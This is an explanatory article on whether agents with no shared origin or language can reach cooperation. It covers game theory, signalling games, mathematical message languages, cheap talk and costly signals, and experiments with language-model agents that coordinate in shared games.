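# Whether agents of unknown origin can reach cooperation through signals and shared games

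## What is the problem of cooperating with an agent of unknown origin?

The problem of cooperating with an agent of unknown origin arises when two agents meet, neither knows what the other wants or how it decides, and no court or government has authority over both. The question is whether they can reach a stable way of living side by side, and how much they would need to learn about each other first. An agent is anything that chooses between actions in a way that tends to bring about some outcomes over others, which includes people, states, animals and some computer programs. The problem belongs to political philosophy and to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

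Suppose two uncrewed spacecraft from different stars reach the same moon. One has spare water but is short of metal, and the other has spare metal but is short of water. Each can release a canister of its surplus where the other will find it, or keep the canister and leave. They are on opposite sides of the moon, so each must decide before it can see what the other has done, and neither will come back. To each craft, its own canister is worth 1 and the other's is worth 2. Neither has any record of who built the other.

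Nobody has yet met an extraterrestrial, and guesses about what one would want range from conquest to charity. A similar problem already arises in software, because companies build AI agents separately and then release them into the same markets and networks. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 9% in a very short time and high-frequency trading algorithms played a major role. People who deal with an AI system of uncertain values face a milder version of the problem, because they usually know who made the system and roughly how, whereas they would know neither about an extraterrestrial. They still can't determine the system's goals from that knowledge alone.

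### What knowledge of origin supplies

People rarely know so little about each other. A traveller who meets a stranger on another continent can assume, before either speaks, that the stranger gets hungry, dislikes injury and probably cares about some relatives, because humans share a common ancestry. Shared training can support similar assumptions between machines. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe an AI agent whose opponent learned by the same algorithm from similar data, which gives the agent some reason to expect the opponent to choose as it does. Knowing an agent's maker also helps, because the maker has a track record and can answer questions or complaints.

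Without these, an agent lacks a sensible first estimate. Game theory has a standard method for players who are unsure about each other. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players* (Harsanyi, 1967) gave each player a subjective probability for every possibility it could not rule out. *Bayesian Games* (Endriss, 2024) lists the parts of the resulting model: the players, their actions, a set of possible types for each player, a shared probability distribution over those types, and payoffs that depend on both actions and types.

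For agents of unknown origin, a type is best understood as a joint hypothesis about an agent's values and decision procedure. The agent's values are what its choices aim at, written as a payoff for each outcome. Its decision procedure is the rule it uses to turn values and beliefs into a choice.

The assumption of a shared probability distribution is doubtful here. Bidders at an auction can form similar estimates of their rivals by studying earlier auctions, but the two spacecraft have no earlier meetings to study, and neither has reason to think that the other starts from the same probabilities. Each can still put numbers into the model, but the answer will depend mostly on the numbers it happened to pick.

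### Four unknowns

In Harsanyi's theory, a player may be unsure, for example, of the payoffs, the strategies open to the other players, or the information those players have about the game. For the spacecraft, these become questions about the other's values, its power, and whether it sees the same game. How the other makes decisions is also unknown. This uncertainty is mostly absent from Harsanyi's theory because its players are all Bayesian, meaning that they reason with probabilities in the same general way.

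These can vary independently. The other craft may want metal as badly as it seems to, yet follow a rule that never risks a loss. It may be friendly but too weak to keep a bargain. Or it may be strong enough to take both canisters by force, an option that the example left out.

The two agents may see different games, a possibility that is easy to overlook. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, illustrates how a small change in circumstances can change the game. Two men are in a rowboat, and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake. If they sit one behind the other, each with his own set of oars, each will row whatever the other does. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone turns the boat in circles, so rowing is worthwhile only if the other rows too. If each has his own set of oars but there is no dinner, each may prefer to leave the rowing to the other.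 Someone watching from the shore who didn't know about the dinner could easily mistake one of these situations for another.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The exchange of canisters is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The name comes from a story about two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does, although both would do better if both stayed silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) includes a version in which two people each own a cap and prefer the other's, and the same structure appears in any simple swap where each side values the other's item more than its own. Releasing the canister counts as cooperating and keeping it as defecting. Call the resulting numbers the standard payoffs, with the first number in each cell going to the agent that picks the row:

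| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other craft releases its canister, keeping one's own yields 3 and releasing it yields 2. If the other keeps its canister, keeping yields 1 and releasing yields 0. Keeping the canister, or defecting, is therefore better whatever the other craft does, so two agents that reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 2 each. Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either craft could move from 2 to 3 by keeping its canister.

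This argument does not depend on who the other agent is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, each player needs to know only its own payoffs. Strangers may therefore fail to cooperate even if they understand each other, since defection earns 3 against a partner that is certain to cooperate. The main dispute among decision theorists is about what agents should do when they reason so alike that one agent's choice is evidence of the other's.

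Cooperation can fail even when the two agents have nearly the same values. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two AI agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part. The service is only as good as the worse part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the whole service plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower quality, which they split if they tie. When both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. At every level above 0, each agent gains by going one lower than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and get 2. A bonus of 4 is large on a scale of 7, but the result also holds on longer scales, where the conflict between the agents is tiny by comparison.

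Taking turns would not necessarily solve the spacecraft's problem. In the 18th century, David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but whoever receives help first has no reason to return it, so neither helps and both lose their harvests. Hume's farmer, however, has no kindness for his neighbour and knows that his neighbour has as little for him. The spacecraft have no such certainty about each other, which matters when one must help first.

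Suppose one craft moves first while the other watches. If the first releases its canister, it gets 2 from an agent that releases its own in return and 0 from an agent that takes the canister and leaves. If it keeps its canister, it gets 1, assuming neither agent rewards a refusal. Releasing therefore has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of a return is above one half. So when one agent moves first, its best choice can depend on its beliefs about the other's type, even in a single meeting.

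Strangers can also often refuse to interact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "optional" Prisoner's Dilemma in which, if either player refuses to play, both receive a payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Defection is no longer always the best reply, because refusing is better than playing with a defector. Mutual avoidance is then stable, although both agents receive somewhat less than they would by cooperating.

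### The Stag Hunt

Cooperation may fail even in meetings where neither side is tempted to cheat. The usual model is the Stag Hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who need each other to catch a deer but can each catch a hare alone. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) uses a version in which two hunters who go after the stag together get 4 each, a hunter who goes after it alone gets 0, and a hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does. The spacecraft would be in this position if they found a wreck full of useful parts that neither could open alone.

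Each hunter does best by matching the other's choice, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, but doubt about what the other will do can keep them from reaching it. Hunting stag has the higher average payoff only if the chance that the partner will also hunt stag is above three quarters, since three quarters of 4 is 3. Skyrms points out that a player who has no idea what to expect, and so treats the two choices as equally likely, will hunt hare. So will a pessimist who considers only the worst case. A more trusting agent with the same payoffs will hunt stag, so an agent's values are not always enough to predict what it will do.

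Knowing the other agent's origin would help most in a Stag Hunt. Evidence that the other agent will cooperate can raise the estimated probability of cooperation from one half to above three quarters, and so change the best choice. In a simultaneous Prisoner's Dilemma, the same evidence doesn't remove the reason to defect. Skyrms shows that when the same players are likely enough to face the Prisoner's Dilemma again, the choice between always defecting and cooperating until betrayed has the structure of a Stag Hunt. Trust may therefore be the larger part of the problem for strangers who expect to keep meeting.

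### Modus vivendi

A modest goal for such agents is what political philosophers call a modus vivendi, an arrangement that parties with conflicting values keep because each does better with it than without it. The philosopher John Rawls, in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), gave the typical example of a treaty between two states with opposed interests. Prudent negotiators look for an equilibrium, in game-theoretic terms, by writing the treaty so that neither state would gain by breaking it and both know this. Each state is still ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if circumstances change.

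Rawls thought this too fragile a basis for a democracy. He preferred what he called an overlapping consensus, in which people with opposed religions or philosophies all accept the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. They would keep to the terms even if the balance of power shifted. By contrast, toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century could be only a modus vivendi, because both held that a ruler should repress heresy, and whichever faith became dominant would have abandoned it.

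The British philosopher John Gray has defended the more modest aim. He wrote that "we do not need common values in order to live together in peace" and held that common institutions would be enough, according to *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, a Times Higher Education review of his book. Rossi (2017), in *Can Modus Vivendi Save Liberalism from Moralism?*, traces this position to Gray's view that human values conflict and reason often cannot rank them, so people have to look for terms of peace between ways of life. There is no universal recipe for such terms. Rossi allows that some groups may understand their basic interests in ways that rule out any settlement, but expects this to be rare. That seems plausible for humans, who on Gray's account share some basic interests, but much less secure for an agent that may share none of them.

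Even so, a modus vivendi is the natural aim when nobody can check the other's values. Rawls's citizens can draw their principles from a shared democratic tradition, but the spacecraft have no shared tradition. An overlapping consensus also requires each party to value the terms for their own sake, which an outsider could hardly confirm without some way of inspecting that party's values. A modus vivendi requires only that the other party does better by keeping the terms than by breaking them.

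Rawls's worry about shifts in power still applies. Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, answers it for democracies, using formal models in which self-interested citizens keep upholding the system as power changes hands. This is good evidence that agreements based on self-interest can survive such shifts. But the citizens in those models already share institutions, and two strangers would have to build some first.

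Two agents might look for terms of cooperation in golden-rule reciprocity, where each treats the other as it would want to be treated in the other's place and expects the same in return. This is harder to apply when they want very different things. Whatever the terms, they can't sustain cooperation in a single simultaneous Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. The game has to change, for example through the prospect of another meeting or a penalty for cheating. Each agent also has to know that the other would lose by breaking the terms and understands them in the same way. Without a common language, the agents would have to establish this through acts that each can observe and interpret.

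## How can agents with no shared conventions understand each other's signals?

A signal is an observable act by which one agent can tell another something about itself or the world. It works only if the two agents share a convention that links the act to what it stands for, and people usually agree on new conventions in a language they already share. In *Convention* (1969), the American philosopher David Lewis used a simple game to explain how conventions of meaning could begin without any earlier ones. The game has a sender, who knows something, and a receiver, who can act on it.

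The two spacecraft could play this game. Suppose useful debris sometimes falls on the moon, with equal probability on the north or south side. One craft is in a high orbit and can see where the debris lands, but can't go down to collect it. The other can collect debris but can't see where it fell, and has time to search only one side. The first craft can show a red light or a blue light. If the second searches the right side, they share the find and each get a payoff of 1; otherwise both get 0.

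Neither colour means anything at first. If the sender shows red for north and blue for south, and the receiver searches accordingly, both get 1 every time, and their strategies form an equilibrium. Lewis called such an arrangement a signalling system. The opposite code works equally well, so the two craft must settle on one code without being able to discuss it.

### How a signal acquires meaning

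Lewis's players were sophisticated reasoners who could pick whichever code stood out to both. Skyrms replaced them with players that only repeat what has worked, as *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021) recounts. *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (Barrett, 2006) describes the learning rule with urns. The sender has an urn for each state of the world, each starting with one red ball and one blue ball. The receiver has an urn for each colour of light, each starting with one "north" ball and one "south" ball.

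In every round the sender draws a ball at random from the urn for the state it sees, and shows that colour. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that colour and searches the side marked on it. Both put their balls back. If the search succeeds, each also adds another ball of the kind it drew. Four rounds might go like this:

| Round | Debris | Light | Search | Sender adds | Receiver adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
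| 1 | north | red | north | red ball to north urn | north ball to red urn |
| 2 | south | red | north | nothing | nothing |
| 3 | south | blue | south | blue ball to south urn | south ball to blue urn |
| 4 | north | red | north | red ball to north urn | north ball to red urn |

The sender's north urn now holds three red balls and one blue, and the receiver's red urn holds three north balls and one south. Averaged over both sides, the chance of a successful search has risen from 50% to about 59%. The first success was luck, but it made another success of the same kind more likely. After 100 successes on each side with the same pairings, the chance would be about 98%.

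The amount of meaning in a signal can also be measured. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, uses a standard formula that compares how likely each state is after the signal with how likely it was before:

information in signal m = Σ P(state | m) × log₂ [ P(state | m) / P(state) ]

The sum runs over all the states. Before the first round, a red light leaves the chance of debris in the north at one half, so it carries no information. After the fourth round, it raises that chance to about 69% and carries 0.11 bits. In a perfect code, it raises the chance to 100% and carries one bit, exactly the amount needed to identify which of the two sides has the debris.

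Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in 2009 that, in this smallest game, the urn rule converges with probability one to a signalling system, which is a perfect code, when the two states are equally likely. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) built on this result. But convergence can be slow. Barrett ran 1,000 simulations of a million rounds each, and in three of them the overall success rate was still below 80% at the end, though these also eventually approached a signalling system.

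### Where larger games get stuck

The guarantee does not hold with more than two states. Barrett counted a run as a failure if its success rate was below 80% after a million rounds. With equal numbers of states and signals, 9.6% of runs failed with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight.

Suppose debris can also land at the equator, and the sender has a green light as well. The agents may settle into a code in which red and green both mean north, while blue means either south or equator. They then succeed two thirds of the time. The receiver can't improve on this alone, because if it searches the south after a blue light, it misses debris at the equator, and vice versa. The sender can't either, because if it showed green for the equator, the receiver would still search the north. To do better, both would have to change together, but neither has a way to propose it.

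Hu and colleagues proved that under the urn rule, the expected payoff rises on average and converges for any number of states and signals. But the final code may contain synonyms, where several signals stand for one state, and bottlenecks, where one signal stands for several states. Even so, all of Barrett's runs ended with a success rate better than chance.

Agents find it even harder to learn a code when some states are much more common than others. When one of three states occurred 80% of the time and the others 10% each, none of Barrett's 100 runs reached a perfect code. A receiver that ignores the signals and always prepares for the common state is right 80% of the time, so it has little to gain from learning more. This is a serious weakness for strangers, because the signals they most need may be for rare emergencies.

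Small changes to the game or the learning rule help a lot. With three states, one spare signal cut the failure rate from 12% to 1.5% in 200 runs, and with two spare signals no run failed. With four states, removing a ball after each failure raised the share of successful runs from 78.1% to 99.2%, because the agents could forget a bad convention. Removing two balls lowered it to 76.0%, because the agents also forgot good conventions.

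Experiments by Cochran and Barrett suggest that people use a different rule, keeping a fixed code and changing part of it only after several failures in a row. According to *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games*, players using this rule reach a perfect code with probability one for any number of states, as long as at least one of them waits for a second failure before changing. Waiting helps even when the current code is bad, because if neither player waits in a two-state game, both may change at once, fail again and change back indefinitely.

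All these codes have one signal for each state, but a language can cover far more if its signals have parts that combine, such as one for colour and another for shape. Freeborn argues that receivers in the standard models learn only what each whole combination calls for, and if they lose the meaning of one part, they lose the other as well. He proposes a receiver that reinforces its response to each part separately. Human subjects do something similar, and can work out new combinations from familiar parts. Whether an agent of unknown origin would do so depends on how it learns, which a human sender could not take for granted.

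### Languages built from mathematics

Learning by reinforcement also needs many rounds in quick succession. A radio message to another star may take decades to arrive, and its sender can't watch what the receiver does with it. The mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed a language for this situation in *Lincos* (1960). His message begins with numbers, shown as rows of pulses. Many examples then place an unfamiliar signal between a longer row and a shorter one, so that a receiver could guess that it means "greater than". Freudenthal introduces arithmetic and logic in the same way. He later adds units of time, and then human behaviour, which he presents in scenes where imaginary speakers set each other mathematical problems and comment on the answers. A receiver might learn words for asking a question and for good and bad from these scenes.

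CosmicOS, a later project by the computer scientist Paul Fitzpatrick, develops this idea by making the message a computer program. It also starts with numbers, then teaches a small programming language, and later parts use that language to run simulations. A receiver that has decoded the early parts can run the rest on its own machine. If it has misread the sign for addition, some sums will soon come out wrong. The receiver can therefore correct many of its mistakes without a reply from the sender.

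Mathematics is a sensible starting point because any agent that can build a radio probably knows some. Both languages still rely on the receiver to recognise that the pulses are a message and that the examples are examples. The receiver's interpretations also get harder to check as the languages move beyond mathematics, so the two spacecraft could agree on all of arithmetic and still not know how to ask for water. In one of Freudenthal's scenes, the word that follows a right answer could mean "good", "correct", "finished" or "your turn". A receiver light years away can't test a guess by using the word and seeing what happens.

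### Knowing when a message has worked

Juba and Sudan (2007) modeled communication without a common language mathematically. One agent, the user, wants something from another, the server. In the first case they studied, the user wants the answer to a computational problem too hard for it to solve alone.

The theory rests on two definitions in the lecture slides *Semantic Communication* (2009). A server is helpful if some user could get the right answer from it to every question, whatever state the server starts in. A user is universal if it gets the right answer, with high probability, from every helpful server. A universal user must therefore be able to get answers from a helpful server whatever language the server uses.

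Juba and Sudan proved that a universal user exists for the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question. One example is deciding which player can win certain games on very large boards. The user tries possible interpretations of the server's signals one at a time. Each interpretation is a program for putting questions to the server and reading its replies. The user asks its question, then checks the answer by asking the server further questions. For problems in PSPACE, a technique called an interactive proof lets a questioner with little computing power catch a wrong answer with high probability, however powerful the server is. If the answer fails the check, the user tries the next interpretation. Because the server is helpful, at least one program on the list can communicate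 with it, so the user eventually reaches one that works.

The method works only because the user can sense success, meaning it can judge from its own side of the conversation whether it got what it wanted. Suppose two servers both know the answer to a yes-or-no question, but one signals yes with a long pulse and the other with a short one. Each is helpful, because a user that knew its code would get the right answer. But a user that can't check the answer can't tell which server it has met, and will get the wrong answer from one of them. It could practise on questions it can already answer, as Lincos starts with easy sums. That would help with most servers, though a server might use one code for easy questions and another for hard ones.

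In *Universal Semantic Communication II*, Juba and Sudan (2009) extended the theory from solving computational problems to goals in general. They proposed that two agents can communicate without a common language when their goals are verifiable and compatible. If the spacecraft's goal is to get a canister of water, it can verify success by weighing what it receives, but it can't directly verify that it has made the other craft friendly.

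The main objection to the theory is the number of attempts it can require. An interpretation that takes b bits to write down is one of about 2^b of the same length, so a user that tries them in order may need about a million attempts for a 20-bit interpretation and a trillion for a 40-bit one. Useful programs are usually much longer than 40 bits, so the search would take too long even for the spacecraft.

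Two later papers propose ways to avoid this search. Juba and Vempala, in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, showed that for simple goals the user's task is the same as a well-studied machine learning problem, in which a learner makes a prediction, finds out whether it was right, and adjusts. If a fast learning method exists for a family of codes, the user can use it instead of the blind search. Juba and Sudan (2010), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, let each side begin with beliefs about which codes a partner is likely to use. If those beliefs overlap, the user can try the likely codes first. The spacecraft can't count on this overlap, because they know nothing of each other's origin.

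A shared game gives both agents a result they can sense. In the debris game, the receiver knows at once whether it has found anything, and the sender knows when it gets its share. Neither has to understand the other's words to learn that the last exchange worked. The reward must follow soon enough for each agent to connect it with the signal, and it must depend on the receiver understanding the signal. If both agents would win anyway, they learn nothing about each other's code by playing.

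Both agents' payoffs also need to favour the same outcomes. Suppose that in a standard Prisoner's Dilemma, one craft shows a green light whenever it is going to release its canister. A receiver that has learned this code still does best in a single meeting by keeping its own canister, so the sender learns to stop showing the light or to show it dishonestly. An agent can understand a signal without knowing whether the sender is sincere. Strangers would do better to build a vocabulary in games they win or lose together before using it where their interests conflict.

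### AI agents with unfamiliar partners

Computer scientists have studied a practical version of this problem since 2010, when Stone, Kaminka, Kraus and Rosenschein named it ad hoc teamwork. *RECOLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) restates the definition as an agent working effectively with teammates it has never seen, without arranging anything in advance. The agent usually keeps a list of possible teammate types, watches how the new teammate behaves, and switches to the best response to the type that fits.

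Wallace and colleagues tested whether a language model could identify a partner's type in Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare and serve food together. The model saw a summary of the partner's first moves and chose among five types. Given recorded examples for comparison, it was right 77% to 96% of the time, depending on the kitchen, while random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. But in the kitchen where it was right 92% of the time, the team scored 121 points on average, against 188 for a team that knew the type from the start. The researchers had also created all five types themselves, so a partner of unknown origin might not belong to any of them.

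Most current AI agents use human language, so they begin with far more in common than the spacecraft, but they still have to settle conventions for each new task. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 32 language models do this. Two agents each received a map of the same six-by-six maze with about half the squares blanked out, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move and had up to 50 turns of conversation, with no set format for describing positions or moves. Each pair's score was the fraction of the shortest route it covered, with 1 for reaching the goal.

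Nearly all the models did worse working with a copy of themselves than working alone, even when the model working alone also had its information split over two maps. In one conversation between two copies of grok-3, one agent gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. Their first exchanges didn't expose the mistake because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order. As with the spacecraft, two codes fit everything the agents had said so far, and they needed an example that fit only one.

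When different models worked together, the opening message strongly affected their results. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini scored an average of 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did. In its opening message, o3 set out a coordinate system, fixed the starting position and asked for the missing squares. When it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's looser style. Davidson and colleagues also let o3 write only the opening message before a second copy of the weaker model took over, and this alone improved the results substantially. The longer two weak models had talked before o3 joined, the less it helped. This suggests that strangers would benefit from using their first few exchanges to agree on a code.

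Common origin made some difference, as the odds of any disagreement were about 40% lower when a model talked to a copy of itself. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite did no better with the stronger gpt-4.1 than with its own copy, but it did well with another Gemini model. These models date from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed since. The lesson from the coordinate mistake is more lasting, because the mistake comes from ambiguous messages and a much more capable agent could still make it if it didn't think to check.

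Understanding a partner is also of little use to an agent that doesn't act on it. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, studied language models in Overcooked with partners that switch between tasks such as chopping and washing. Their agent gives each possible task a probability and updates it whenever the partner moves:

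new probability of a task ∝ old probability × chance of the observed moves if the partner is doing that task

Suppose an agent thinks its partner is equally likely to be chopping or washing, and then sees the partner step towards the sink. If a washing partner is four times as likely to take that step as a chopping one, the probability of washing rises to 80%. When the partner makes a move that is very unlikely under the agent's settled estimate, the agent stops what it is doing and makes a new plan.

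In the most open kitchen, a comparison agent without this mechanism identified the partner's task almost as often as the new method did, in 78% of cases against 79%. But even when it was right about the partner, it chose an unsuitable task for itself 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the new method. In a kitchen where each player depended on the other for every dish, the new method reduced this rate only from 47% to 42%. With one group of partners, the method replanned twice per game, while simpler rules replanned between 43 and 169 times for similar scores. Agents trained specifically on the game still scored higher in most settings.

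The calculation requires knowing how a partner would move if it were doing a given task. Goel and colleagues had no access to the partner's rule for moving, so their agent used its own rule and assumed the partner would move the same way. That is reasonable for two agents that both chop onions in the same kitchen, but how an agent of unknown origin would move is part of what the observer is trying to find out.

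### Signals made only of numbers

One experiment comes closer to Lewis's game by removing the shared language. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language models played four simple games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. In one condition, each agent could send only a list of ten numbers before choosing a move. The researchers assigned no meaning to the numbers. They told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish, and neither knew the other's instruction.

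The agents mostly sent numbers from the payoff table. In single games, GPT-4o most often sent 5 in the Harmony game, where cooperation is always best and mutual cooperation has a payoff of 5. In the Stag Hunt, it most often sent 4, the payoff for hunting the stag together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the researchers presented the payoffs as prison sentences, 82% of the numbers were either 1, the penalty for mutual cooperation, or 0, the penalty for successful betrayal. The other three models' most frequent numbers also came from the payoffs. The agents' choices varied more when they had to use hexadecimal numbers, which resemble the payoffs less closely.

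Some signals could be understood without any rounds of learning because they referred to a payoff table that both agents could see. In the game Snowdrift, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would prefer the other to clear it. Both get 3 if they share the work, and a driver who leaves it to the other gets 5. In the most common exchange between a cooperative and a selfish copy of GPT-4o, the first agent sent a row of 3s and the second sent a row of 5s. Each was sending the payoff of the outcome it was aiming for, and the first agent then cooperated while the second did not.

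The researchers also tested whether receivers responded to messages by looking for a statistical link between the most frequent number in a message and what its receiver then did. In single games, they found a link in 21 of the 60 testable combinations of model, game and personalities, where chance alone would produce about three. When they replaced the messages with random numbers from outside, they found no link in any of 53 combinations.

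The receivers were therefore sensitive to the numbers, but they may not have understood them as the senders did. Links were about as common, in 23 of 57 combinations, when the senders had followed an instruction to write random numbers. A receiver can evidently react to a pattern that its sender never meant as a message. The sender and receiver in each pair were also copies of the same model, so they had learned about numbers and games from the same data. The experiment is therefore better evidence about agents that share an origin but no common language than about agents of unknown origin.

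The numbers did not reliably help the agents cooperate, either. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 53% of choices when they exchanged decimal numbers, but in only 2% when they wrote in English. With GPT-4o, a cooperative agent and a selfish one cooperated in 34% of choices when they exchanged numbers and 49% when they exchanged no messages. A clear signal may end cooperation as easily as start it, because an agent that reads a row of 0s as a plan to betray it has a good reason to defect.

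## When is a signal of friendly intent worth believing?

A signal of friendly intent is worth believing to the extent that friendly agents send it more often than hostile ones do. Suppose two spacecraft share a code in which a green light promises to release a canister. One sees the other's green light and considers two possible types of sender. A reciprocator cooperates with those who cooperate and stops when a partner betrays it. An exploiter defects whenever it benefits from doing so, and may cooperate first to win trust. The craft that saw the light can update its estimate of the sender's type by the rule that Goel and colleagues' agent applied to its partner's moves in Overcooked.

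If exploiters show the light a third as often as reciprocators do, a receiver who thought the sender was 50% likely to be a reciprocator should raise that estimate to 75% on seeing it. If both types always show the light, the estimate should stay at 50%. So the receiver has to ask what would stop an exploiter from sending the same signal.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a signal cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and binds the sender to nothing. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such talk can still be informative. They imagine a firm with a demanding job and an undemanding one, and an applicant who knows her own ability. If she prefers the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays more, she will always claim high ability, and the firm learns nothing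 from her claim.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when interests overlap only partly. Suppose one craft needs between 0 and 100 litres of water, with every amount equally likely, and the other wants to supply exactly the amount needed. The first craft would like 10 litres more than it needs. For both, too much water is as bad as too little. The craft can't credibly name an exact figure, because it would add 10 litres to the truth and the donor would subtract them again. But it can credibly send one of two vague messages:

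| Amount needed | Message | Amount supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 litres | "little" | 15 litres |
| 30 litres or more | "much" | 65 litres |

A craft that needs 20 litres would like 30. Asking for "much" would give it 35 litres more than it wants, while asking for "little" would leave it only 15 litres short, so it truthfully asks for "little". When a craft wants 10 litres more than it needs, no code with more than two messages is stable. If it wanted 25 extra litres or more, even two messages would fail. The calculation assumes that the donor knows how much the other craft would like to exaggerate, which a stranger would not know.

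A promise to cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma gives the receiver no reason to believe it. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if the receiver's belief would give the sender a reason to carry it out. "I will cooperate" is neither. At the standard payoffs, if the light persuades the other craft to release its canister, a craft that plans to release its own gets 2 instead of 0, and one that plans to keep its own gets 3 instead of 1. A craft with either plan gains 2, so it will show the light. Even if the other craft believes the signal, the sender still does better by defecting.

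People behave much as this argument predicts. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports an experiment in Barcelona in which one student in each pair marked an intended move on a slip of paper before both chose. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, 71 of the 90 senders marked cooperation, but only seven of them cooperated, and only six of the receivers did.

### Promises in a Stag Hunt

In a Stag Hunt, a promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best to do the same. Talk should therefore help the hunters reach the better equilibrium, but the game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that the promise may still carry no information. In his version, two stag hunters get 9 each and two hare hunters get 7 each. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8, because nobody competes for the hares. A hunter who has decided on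 hare therefore gains if the partner hunts stag, and will make the same promise as an honest hunter.

Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would help anyway. Charness tested this on pairs of students with three sets of payoffs, including Aumann's multiplied by ten. Without messages, both students hunted stag in 16% of pairings. When senders wrote their message before choosing a move, a promise to hunt stag led both to do so in 282 of 315 cases, or 90%. The same kind of message failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which suggests that the students were not simply keeping their word.

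The order of events mattered. When senders chose their move before writing the message, both players hunted stag in only 38% of pairings. Two of the six groups hunted stag almost every time, while two others soon settled on hare. The payoffs are the same in either order, so the difference probably comes from how people think about promises, and an agent of unknown origin may not think about them that way. Even among people, messages do not always lead to cooperation. In *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 2000), both players could send messages in a similar game. According to Charness, 81% of the messages promised the equivalent of stag, but players chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% when they could not communicate.

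Aumann's objection depends on the hare hunter getting 8 instead of 7 when its partner hunts stag, which gives it a reason to lie about its plans. In Skyrms's version, a hare hunter gets the same whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing by lying. Skyrms's version also requires less trust, because hunting stag is the better choice once the partner is more than three-quarters likely to do the same, compared with seven-eighths under Aumann's payoffs. If strangers can choose their first joint task, they should look for one in which an agent that backs out gains nothing by misleading its partner.

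### Paying for trust

A costly signal takes enough effort or resources that only some kinds of sender find it worth sending. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) explains the economist Michael Spence's example of education. An employer can't see how able a worker is but can see a degree. If able workers find studying easier, there may be a level of education that only they will complete for a higher wage. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that animals send similar signals. On his account, a strong deer grows extra large antlers to show that it can survive with such a handicap.

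The spacecraft could try this by destroying something valuable where the other can see it. Suppose the loss is the same for both types, and an agent gets 1 from mutual defection if the other does not trust it. Let the continuation probability, δ, be the chance that another round follows the current one.

| | Value of trust in one meeting | Value of trust if δ = 0.9 | Left after paying 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
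| Reciprocator | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 | 5 |
| Exploiter | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 | −3 |

In a single meeting, a reciprocator gains 1 point from being trusted and an exploiter gains 2. An exploiter would therefore send any signal that a reciprocator would, and only exploiters would send one that required giving up between 1 and 2 points. If the chance of another round, δ, is 0.9, the two agents can expect 1 ÷ (1 − δ) = 10 rounds. The reciprocator gains 1 point in each round, while the exploiter gains 2 in the first and nothing afterwards, because its partner stops cooperating. A signal that requires giving up 5 points is then worth sending only for the reciprocator.

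Any sacrifice between 2 and 10 would also separate reciprocators from exploiters, and one just above 2 wastes the least. If δ is one half or lower, no sacrifice works, because trust is worth no more to the reciprocator than to the exploiter. The example also assumes that the exploiter defects at once. If it cooperated for five rounds first, trust would be worth about 5.3 to it, so it would gain by sacrificing 5 to be trusted.

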